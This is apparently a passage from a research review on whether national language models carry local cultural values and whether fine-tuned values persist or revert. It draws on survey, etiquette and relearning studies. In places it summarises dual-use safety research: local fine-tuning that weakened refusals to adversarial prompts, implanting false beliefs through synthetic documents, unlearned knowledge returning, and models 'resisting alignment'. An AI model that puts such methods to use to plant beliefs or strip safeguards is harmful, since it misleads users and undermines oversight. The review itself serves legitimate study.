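A value of 1 means that no culture had a better adapter than its own. The instruction-tuned Llama reached 0.76 after survey training, so a culture's own adapter typically scored about three quarters as high as the best adapter for that culture. What the adapters learned was therefore not mainly about their own culture.

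Adilazuarda and colleagues then added Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd's short stories about etiquette. The table gives the C-DIST scores of three instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Survey only | Survey and Wikipedia | Survey and NormAd | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

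Only the combination of survey data and NormAd improved distinctiveness in all three models, although according to the paper's summary such narratives improve it "consistently". Combining all three sources lowered the distinctiveness score for two of the models. The etiquette stories raised Llama's offensiveness score from 29.6 to 40.9, whereas Gemma's rose by less than a point and Qwen's fell slightly.

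C-DIST would also give a model a perfect score of 1 if all ten adapters made it behave identically, because each culture's own adapter would tie for best. Qwen's high scores might therefore come from adapters that hardly changed it. The evidence for Llama is stronger because the paper also ranks the adapters on each culture, and the cultures' own adapters moved up the ranking once the training included etiquette stories.

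Training on narratives alone damaged other abilities. Gemma scored 8.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, after training only on NormAd. Random guessing among four options would score about 25, so the model had presumably stopped answering in the required form. It scored 55.2 when the survey questions were added back to the training data.

### From one language to another

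A national model often has to work in several languages. Singapore's covers a whole region, and a Ukrainian citizen might write in Ukrainian or Russian. *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, by Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, is an early study of how values spread between languages. It used models with at most 1.2 billion parameters from Google's mT5, a multilingual family that predates chat assistants.

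Researchers trained mT5 further on text in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, using 2,000 or 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran. They also trained it on English news from the New Yorker, Reuters and Fox News. The models then answered 237 World Values Survey (WVS) questions in 13 languages by filling a gap with one of two words, such as "important" or "unimportant".

Training on two thousand sentences of news or Wikipedia changed between 7 and 35 per cent of the answers, depending on the test language. Training on the religious texts changed between 9 and 43 per cent. More sentences usually changed more answers, and the number of sentences mattered more than their language or source. On average, only 14 per cent of the changes were unique to one training language. Of the three news sources, Reuters tended to cause the most changes, although the researchers had chosen it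 as the politically neutral one.

It is doubtful that the models were absorbing opinions from the text. The Bible sentences were the same in all four languages, so if a particular verse caused a change, it should have done so in each language. Choenni and colleagues estimated which training examples influenced the models' answers and found that under 5 per cent of the most influential sentences matched across languages. The content did have some effect, since the Bible and the Quran differed most in their influence on answers to questions about religion.

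The changes often moved answers away from local opinion. After training on either religious text, the correlation between answers in German and German survey results rose, by 0.11 or 0.18 depending on the text. But answers in Urdu, Serbian and Vietnamese moved away from the opinions of Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam, by 0.06 to 0.15. The models matched human values poorly before and after training, so many of these answers may have been near-ties that any training could change. A model can change many of its survey answers without acquiring the values of any culture.

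Larger models give more encouraging results, at least within one survey. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) trained models on English material, then tested them on WVS questions in the languages of the target cultures. Most matched local answers better. Qwen2.5 7B had not improved in English, but its accuracy in predicting individuals' answers rose by 1.43 per cent in the other languages. Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, likewise found that fine-tuning Llama 2 in different languages changed its answers to cultural questions. Values seem to transfer between languages, but these tests don't establish that they also transfer to other kinds of task.

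### Six Indian models

National models trained for general use provide a harder test, because their developers did not train them on the researchers' questions. Agarwal and colleagues tested six Indian models (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) and six global ones (GPT-4o, Mistral 3.1, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma and the multilingual Aya).

The researchers used four tasks, two on values and two on customs. The values tasks were the ten-question cultural map and a set of 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For example, 70 per cent of Indians call drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, compared with 16 per cent of Americans. One customs task used factual questions from CulturalBench, 46 about India and 20 about the United States, and the other used etiquette scenarios from NormAd.

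With the default prompt, the United States is closer to India on the map than any of the Indian models, but with some other prompts Sarvam-M is closer than the United States.

A model can differ from Indian opinion without matching American opinion, as Sarvam-M did on military rule. On the opinion questions, Krutrim-2, Gemma and Aya resembled neither country. Their average similarity to the two was below 0.48, the similarity between Indian and American opinion. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this might be acceptable in a global model but is clearly a failure in one made for India.

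They also had 115 Indian participants write about a favourite festival, a food and a public figure, and draft an email asking their boss for leave, while an Indian or a global model suggested text. Suggestions from both kinds of model made the writing more Western or made Indian life seem exotic. This is some of the most useful evidence here, because it doesn't depend on how a model handles survey questions, and people do use these models to write.

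### Comparing national models with their starting points

Agarwal and colleagues also used the CulturalBench questions to compare four of the Indian models with the models their developers started from. Chae and colleagues gave ten models exam questions covering six countries, which allows the same comparison for two derivatives of Llama 3 8B, Typhoon and a Nordic model from the research centre AI Sweden. They took the questions from naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams, and used those about Norway for the Nordic model.

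| Starting model → national model | Questions on the home country | Questions on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra 7B | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata 7B | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta 8B | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M 24B | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |
| Llama 3 8B → Typhoon 8B | 47% → 46% | 97% → 93% |
| Llama 3 8B → Nordic-Llama3 8B | 62% → 61% | 97% → 83% |

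The home-country score fell in five of the six pairs, mostly by very little. Each of CulturalBench's 46 Indian questions is worth about 2 percentage points, so the changes for Sarvam-M and Aryabhatta amount to roughly one question each, while Gajendra's score fell by nearly six questions. Agarwal and colleagues report even the one-question changes as statistically significant, but their tests apparently count repeated answers to the same questions, which can't show that the result would hold for new ones.

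All of these questions test knowledge, not values, though the etiquette scenarios come a little closer to judgement. In an earlier version of *Fluent but Culturally Distant*, Agarwal and colleagues tested five Indian models on etiquette scenarios that named only the country. The models averaged 39 per cent on the Indian scenarios, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and local training again brought little or no gain over the starting models.

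Chae and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers to rate open-ended answers from 1 to 5. In Thai, Typhoon scored 3.0 for both fluency and fit with Thai society, while Llama 3 scored 1.0 for fluency and 3.5 for fit. Llama's answers may have fit the culture fairly well despite the lowest possible fluency score because they gave sensible advice in English. If so, local training improved the model's Thai but not what it said about Thailand. In Norwegian, the Nordic model scored lower than Llama on both fluency (1.3 against 2.6) and cultural fit (1.8 against 2.9). With 15 raters for six languages, each language had only two or three, so small differences mean little.

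Some local companies that trained their own models did better. HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, answered 72 per cent of the Korean questions correctly, about 14 points more than Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model, although GPT-4o reached 88. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B did best on the Chinese questions, with 85 per cent to GPT-4o's 82. Unlike the makers of Typhoon, these developers could include local text in training from the start. They are also large technology companies, so skill and money could explain part of their success.

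Local training did have a clear effect on safety. Chae and colleagues tested whether 750 adversarial prompts could make each model produce harmful text. The prompts worked 15.6 per cent of the time on Llama 3 8B and about two to three times as often on Typhoon and the Nordic model. Each team either built on Meta's assistant and weakened its refusals in training, or built on the base model, which lacked those refusals, and didn't add enough of its own.

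### Evaluations from 2026

Some newer evidence suggests otherwise. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* compared American and Chinese models on statements from debates and concluded that models reflect the values of the country that developed them. Changing the language of the prompt generally made no significant difference. If that conclusion is right, a model's origin influences its responses well beyond survey questions.

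*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* reports a different result for Chinese models. Three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family landed in the self-expressive half of the cultural map, like all the others. Both findings can be true, because Chinese models could be closer to Chinese values than American models are and still land in the same half. Neither finding is about national derivatives. A Chinese company that controls every stage of training may well produce a model with Chinese values, but that doesn't mean a Thai or Polish team can instill its own country's values by controlling only the last stage.

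In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) included regional models and models fine-tuned for a culture. They recruited over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and compared the models' value profiles with those of the full national samples. As a baseline, they compared small random groups of participants with the same samples. Telling the models whom to play brought their value profiles closer to those of the full samples, but all kinds of model were still further away than the random groups.

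The remaining error was systematic. Participants had described both their own values and those they thought their community expected of them, and in nearly every culture the models' answers were closer to the expected values. The answers also tended to resemble those of people aged 18 to 44 more than those of older people. Because these were simulations, the results don't show the models' default values. But they suggest that a model can learn what people in a country think their community expects without learning what they privately think.

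Yao and colleagues also used each participant's answers to a standard questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, which changes what one should expect from survey training. Participants' priorities depended heavily on the subject, with conformity outweighing self-direction in questions about law and rights, and the reverse in questions about personal life choices.

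A language model translated the participants' stated priorities into the questionnaire's terms, and its errors would push the figure towards 50. Even so, if a person's own survey answers predict so little of what that person would do at a family dinner or at work, a model trained on survey answers can't be expected to predict it either.

### Why local training might not carry over

Foreign values probably do survive from the original model, which is what governments tend to worry about most, but that doesn't explain all of the results. Agarwal and colleagues report that regional training sometimes moved a model further from Indian culture than where it started, which surviving values couldn't cause. They also describe Krutrim-2 as apparently pretrained from scratch in India, yet it did no better. If that description is right, the model inherited no foreign weights, although it could have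 picked up foreign values from English web pages.

Too little local data is a stronger explanation, and none of these studies rules it out. Adilazuarda and colleagues trained on only a few opinions for each culture, and most of the developers in Chae and colleagues' study don't disclose their data. Typhoon's ratings do suggest that the amount of text that makes a model fluent may not be enough to make it fit the culture. Excluding data can also matter. According to *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), DeepSeek deliberately filtered material that reflected specifically American views out of the training data for its V2 model, which then did worse on tests of alignment with the United States.

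*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* argues that the ten-question map could be a poor measure that makes a successful model look like a failure, which may explain some of the distances. *GYROval* (2026) found that models' scores on cultural values could shift by more than 20 per cent of the scale when the role, topic or language changed, although the models stayed in the same order. This makes the claim that a national model is less Indian than an average American less certain than the claim that it is no more Indian than its starting model. But bad surveys can't explain all the results, because the evidence from Chae and colleagues' raters and from the Indian participants' essays didn't come from surveys and still showed local models falling short.

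The training examples may themselves contain foreign values. Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra all relied on English instruction data machine-translated into Indian languages. Suppose a user in one English example asks how to tell his parents that he is taking a job in another city, and the response says that it is his life and he should set boundaries. A perfect Hindi translation would give the same advice. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards the stances in its examples, so thousands of such translations could teach an Indian model American family values. Responses written by a foreign model carry the same risk.

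This fits the Indian results well, but Agarwal and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and didn't train a model to test it. The adapters in *From Surveys to Narratives* were trained on opinions from local respondents, so translation can't explain why they learned so little about their own cultures. Sahu and colleagues' mostly translated examples barely improved a model's grasp of etiquette, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but they didn't compare those examples with native writing. A team could make that comparison by collecting Hindi answers to the same prompts from Indian writers and training a second copy of the model on them. If the two copies gave different advice on subjects that neither set of answers covers, translation would be a likely cause.

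Having local people choose between a foreign model's responses may not solve the problem. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons users gave for preferring one response over another in PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 per cent of the comments mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 per cent factual accuracy. Even when the two responses differed most in the values they expressed, only 10.4 per cent of comments mentioned values. Some users may have cared about values without saying so. But an Indian annotator asked only to pick the better response could easily choose clear, useful advice that few Indian families would follow.

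## Do the old defaults return after further training?

A national model rarely stays as its makers released it. A bank might fine-tune PLLuM to answer customers, or a ministry might train it on tax law, and their training data would be unlikely to include examples about divorce or the Church. If such training makes the Polish defaults fade and foreign ones return, the government would lose control over the model's values when someone trains it again. The evidence on whether this happens comes mostly from studies of skills, facts and the sentiment of film reviews, and very little of it concerns values.

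### Why a relearning test needs a control

A relearning test takes a model that no longer shows some behaviour, trains it to show the behaviour again, and measures how quickly it returns. If a few training steps are enough, the earlier training probably suppressed the behaviour but left most of what produced it in the weights. But models learn some behaviours quickly even if they never had them. Almost any model could learn to end its replies with "Smacznego" from a handful of examples, whether or not it had done so before. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with measuring relearning time.

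The natural baseline is a control model that never had the behaviour. One way to express the comparison is

savings = 1 − (steps the tested model needs ÷ steps the control needs)

A model that relearns in 20 steps has savings of 0.9 if the control needs 200 steps, but only 0.2 if the control needs 25. Without the control, both results would look like a fast return. Comparison with a control can even reverse the conclusion. *UNO* (2025) removed image categories from image generators, then retrained them briefly on examples. The face generators recovered more of what they had lost than a control that had never trained on it, while the handwritten-digit generators recovered less than their control.

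In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually clean version of the test on language. They pretrained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control on the English half alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's outputs in both languages until the two models behaved almost identically. When they next trained both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the control.

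Two national models could therefore give the same answers to every survey question and still differ in which values they would readily relearn. Training a fresh network on a model's outputs does not seem to transfer the hidden skill, but this is impractical for a small country because even the less demanding method that Lee and colleagues developed took, at full strength, 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed to train from scratch.

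### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known reason to expect old behaviour to return. It argues that language models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to spring back towards what they learned in pretraining. It treats the model as a program for compressing text. A good predictor needs few bits to store each token, so training a model on several datasets amounts to compressing them all with the same limited set of weights. Fitting the largest dataset best saves the most bits overall.

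Suppose there is a large pretraining set, a much smaller alignment set, and a third set, smaller still, that disturbs the model. As the third set grows, the model compresses both of the others less well. Ji and colleagues derive how the two losses compare:

loss of fit to the alignment set ∝ k × loss of fit to the pretraining set, where k = size of pretraining set ÷ size of alignment set

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where dataset size corresponds to stiffness. The same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one. If a foreign developer pretrained a model on 10 trillion tokens and a local team fine-tuned it on 10 million, k would be a million. If the local team instead used 150 billion tokens, as the Polish team did, k would be about 67. On this account, continued pretraining should preserve local values far better than training on a small set of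 examples.

The numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula leaves out constants that could be large. It also describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, but a national model learns from them in sequence, with the local data near the end, and recent data may have more influence than its size suggests. The derivation also assumes that the datasets are independent, but a foreign model's pretraining text already includes some Polish opinion.

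Ji and colleagues tested for resistance by measuring whether a model moves backward along its training path more easily than forward. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models and saved three copies of each along the way. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward). The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. For Llama 3 8B on the Alpaca dataset, one backward loss was 0.227, compared with 0.323 forward. Other differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 compared with 0.1721.

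The consistency is impressive, but the two directions use different texts. An earlier copy's answers might be easier to predict, or a copy with more training might fit any answer of this kind better. Training one separate model on both sets of answers would have shown whether one set was easier to predict.

### From good reviews to bad ones

The experiments on rebound are closer to what a government would worry about. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. To test a model, they gave it the first few tokens of a review, let it write the rest, and used a classifier to count how often the result was positive.

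Models with more positive training wrote more positive reviews at first. But after a little negative training, their scores fell faster and ended up lower than those of models with less positive training. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast decline to rebound and the slow decline to resistance, as the model approaches its pretrained behaviour. They saw a similar pattern with safe and unsafe replies instead of reviews.

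A model with a higher score has further to fall, which could explain the faster drop but not why it finished lower, so the result is more than new training overriding old. The second stage also taught the models to write negative reviews, so the drop isn't purely a return to pretraining. A useful control would be a base model trained only on the negative reviews. If it ended up just as negative, the scores could have levelled off because the models had learned all they could from those reviews, which would have little to do with pretraining.

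Rebound was stronger in larger models among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also increased with pretraining in copies of the small model TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues concede that they didn't test elasticity systematically over the whole course of training. If the trend holds for current models, local training could become less durable each time a programme such as AI Singapore adopts a better foreign base model.

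### Which examples pull a model back?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for this pull in individual training examples. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, they ranked 15,000 ordinary instruction examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly training on an example would change the model's weights. They then fine-tuned assistants on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 from the middle of the range, or 3,000 chosen at random.

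Training on large-gradient examples moved the models closest to their base versions and furthest from the original assistants. For Llama 3.1 8B, divergence from the base model was 0.51 after training on large-gradient examples, 0.55 after random ones and 0.68 after medium-gradient ones. Divergence from the original assistant was 0.14, 0.11 and 0.06, in the same order. Qwen2.5 7B followed the same pattern, and in both models safety declined most after training on large-gradient examples.

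The defaults that returned may have been partly stylistic. The examples with large gradients tended to be short-answer tasks such as classification, where a chatty assistant's usual reply is much longer than the expected one or two words. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed back towards the base model's weights and found only modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41), all in the final layer. Still, if the result applies to values, fine-tuning PLLuM to sort customer complaints could disturb its defaults more than training it on long explanations of tax law would.

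### A thin change over an old skill

Jain and colleagues' small models, which kept an old counting method under a "wrapper", are evidence of how old defaults might return. After the models had learned to count a new symbol, the researchers trained them to count the original one again. They compared them with a control model that had learned to count the new symbol in pretraining but had never learned to count the original. The fine-tuned models recovered the old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of practice with both symbols, and within about 3,000 steps if it had not. The control needed about 4,500 steps and succeeded only with the higher of two learning rates.

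Fine-tuning didn't always leave the old method in place. Jain and colleagues saw the models' attention shift away from the original symbol when they used the higher learning rate and training data that offered no shortcut through the old skill. So how deeply fine-tuning changes a model can depend on the training setup as well as on what the model learned before.

They also tested models that write short children's stories. These models learned to include plot twists in pretraining, then learned to leave them out in fine-tuning. The table shows how often twists appeared during retraining in the two versions that started with the same rate of twists as a control model whose pretraining data had none.

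| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 3,000 steps, nobody could tell from the stories which model had once known how to write a twist, so a relearning test needs early and frequent measurements. The figures are also rough. They are all close to multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories, in which case the lead of 44 over 31 per cent would be a difference of two stories. The loss curves are stronger evidence. The suppressed models' loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

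### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger used three methods to make Llama 3 8B "unlearn" a set of facts, such as the years of historical events. To avoid reteaching the facts they would test, they retrained the model on four fifths of the set and tested it on the rest. Knowing when one event happened shouldn't help a model guess when an unrelated one did, so any recovery on the untrained facts must come from knowledge still in the weights.

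The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, it was at least 88 per cent with all three methods. Guessing among four options already gives 25 per cent accuracy, so the ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, but the original knowledge was clearly still there.

The result was different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it random birth years for invented people, then made it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. A control model that had never learned the birth years reached 31.2 per cent accuracy after retraining. The original model probably answered nearly every question correctly, in which case those two methods had removed almost all of what it had learned about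 the birth years.

This contrast matters more for national models than the headline figure does. By analogy, a foreign opinion from pretraining would be hard to remove and would return quickly, while a local opinion from a few thousand fine-tuning examples could be lost permanently. An opinion that Google gave Gemma in post-training might be as easy to remove as the birthdays. But the comparison uses just one fine-tuned dataset, and a random birth year is unconnected to anything else the model has learned. Polish views on divorce have many such connections, which might help them last.

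Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even further training on unrelated data almost completely restored models' performance on knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed.

Wording can distort the results of these tests. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearning mostly suppressed the usual form of an answer and left the key word intact. When the prompt supplied the start of the sentence, the model completed it with the "forgotten" name about 90 per cent of the time. A local model might likewise have stopped using the phrase "that is a personal decision" but kept the opinion behind it. Retraining on texts that contain this phrase could then bring back the opinion quickly, and researchers might wrongly attribute its return to the texts' content instead of their wording.

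### Beliefs that survive an argument

Some fine-tuning goes deeper than a wrapper seems to. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave the assistant model Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs by training it on documents that presented them as true. For each belief, another model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained with LoRA.

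One false belief was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The trained model relied on it in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. It mostly kept such beliefs when warned in the prompt that it had just been trained on something false, and through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. In a test on Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken them. When the same claims were only in the system prompt, the model acted on them at first but often abandoned them when challenged. If a ministry relies on a hidden system prompt for local values, a persistent user could get the model to abandon those too.

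The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers on the activations of a smaller Llama to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training cutoff.

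A country's view of divorce or authority is probably closer to the plausible claims, since the model has already read text by many people who hold it. Document variety also mattered a lot, since training on paraphrases gave weaker results. This is a reason to doubt that training on many rewordings of 50 survey opinions, as in CultureLLM, would instill them very deeply.

But Slocum and colleagues say they didn't test normative beliefs, which may behave differently from factual ones. They also challenged beliefs in conversation, without changing the model's weights. A belief that survived those challenges could still disappear after training on a few hundred new examples.

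### Would national values behave in the same way?

Some evidence suggests that post-training hides political values without removing them. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and argues that alignment changes the model only shallowly, leaving its internal partisan structure intact. Amplifying that structure sometimes produced left-leaning text where the researchers expected right-leaning text, so it isn't a simple left-right control that further training could reverse.

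Other experiments suggest that trained values tend to fade. Training on chemistry texts weakened the trained values of all the models in Minder and colleagues' persona experiment. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that trained traits mostly persisted or weakened over repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data. Only continual preference optimisation could reliably strengthen them while keeping the model coherent. Training each new version of a national model on the last version's answers is therefore unlikely, by itself, to strengthen the model's local character.

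Even if the values added by national fine-tuning fade, foreign values don't necessarily return. If elasticity is right, a model drifts back towards its pretraining text, not towards the assistant that a foreign company built from that text. Google's post-training of Gemma, like the Taigi team's, is small compared with the model's pretraining, so further training might weaken both. A question in Polish or Taigi also makes a base model more likely to answer as a local speaker would. The model could then return to an uneven blend of local opinion from the web, rather than to the American-sounding assistant that officials have in mind.

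No published study seems to have trained a model towards one culture, trained it further on neutral or foreign text, and measured its default again, though a limited search could easily have missed one. The closest is probably Liu and colleagues' experiment with partisan copies of Llama, but its second round of fine-tuning used explicit answers to political questions, so it doesn't show whether a default would move back without them. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) fine-tuned six models on World Values Survey data and found that their answers matched the survey better but varied less. The fine-tuned models also used largely different neurons than before. The old values might therefore survive elsewhere in the network, but the study compares the models only before and after one round of tuning.

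### How to run the missing experiment

Researchers could make three copies of one base model. The first would learn a foreign assistant's answers to value questions and then a country's own answers. The second would learn only the local answers, and the third only the foreign ones. The researchers would adjust the training until the first two copies gave the same default answers with the same spread, then train all three further.

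| Copy | Further training | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign, then local | Neutral text | Does the local default fade by itself, and in which direction? |
| Local only | Neutral text | Does it fade in the same way with no foreign post-training to return to? |
| Foreign only | Neutral text | How far does neutral training move any default? |
| Foreign, then local | Foreign answers on half the subjects | How quickly does the foreign default return on the other half? |
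| Local only | Foreign answers on half the subjects | How quickly does a copy pick up that default for the first time? |

The last two rows are the relearning test. The split of subjects follows Deeb and Roger, but values, unlike birthdays, aren't independent. Whether someone accepts divorce is a clue to what they think about obedience, so even a model with no old default would change its answers on subjects it hadn't trained on. The copy with only local training measures that effect. Suppose local training has lowered the share of answers that call divorce a private matter from 75 to 40 per cent. If the first copy returns to 60 per cent in 20 steps and the second takes 80, the savings are 0.75. If both take 80, there is no sign of a hidden default.

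The neutral stage has to be long enough to have an effect. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained the Llama 3.1 8B assistant on maths problems and tested it for personality traits such as narcissism. The shifts became clear only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, roughly the size of LIMA's training set. Neutral training can also make answers less consistent without changing the underlying opinion. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmless code scored on average 60 per cent lower for giving the same answer repeatedly, although most of the answers that varied did so by only one point on the scale. Each question would therefore need to be asked many times at every stage.

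Foreign and local texts for the second stage should cover the same subjects in the same form. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) took this approach, training one copy of Qwen3 8B on political articles from Wikipedia and another on matched articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by xAI's chatbot. The copy trained on Wikipedia adopted left-wing users' positions more often than right-wing users', by 13.1 percentage points. For the copy trained on Grokipedia, the difference was −1.2 points. Because both copies trained on political articles, the slant of the text is a more likely cause of the gap between them than its subject.

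This design can detect only defaults that came from foreign post-training, since every copy was pretrained on the same text. Testing for values from pretraining would require a control model that had never been trained on the foreign opinions. Lee and colleagues were able to build such a control for Korean because they pretrained models of 100 million parameters from scratch and could leave out a whole language. Opinions about marriage and authority appear in almost every kind of text, so they would be much harder to filter out, and a model that small might not give usable answers to questions about them.
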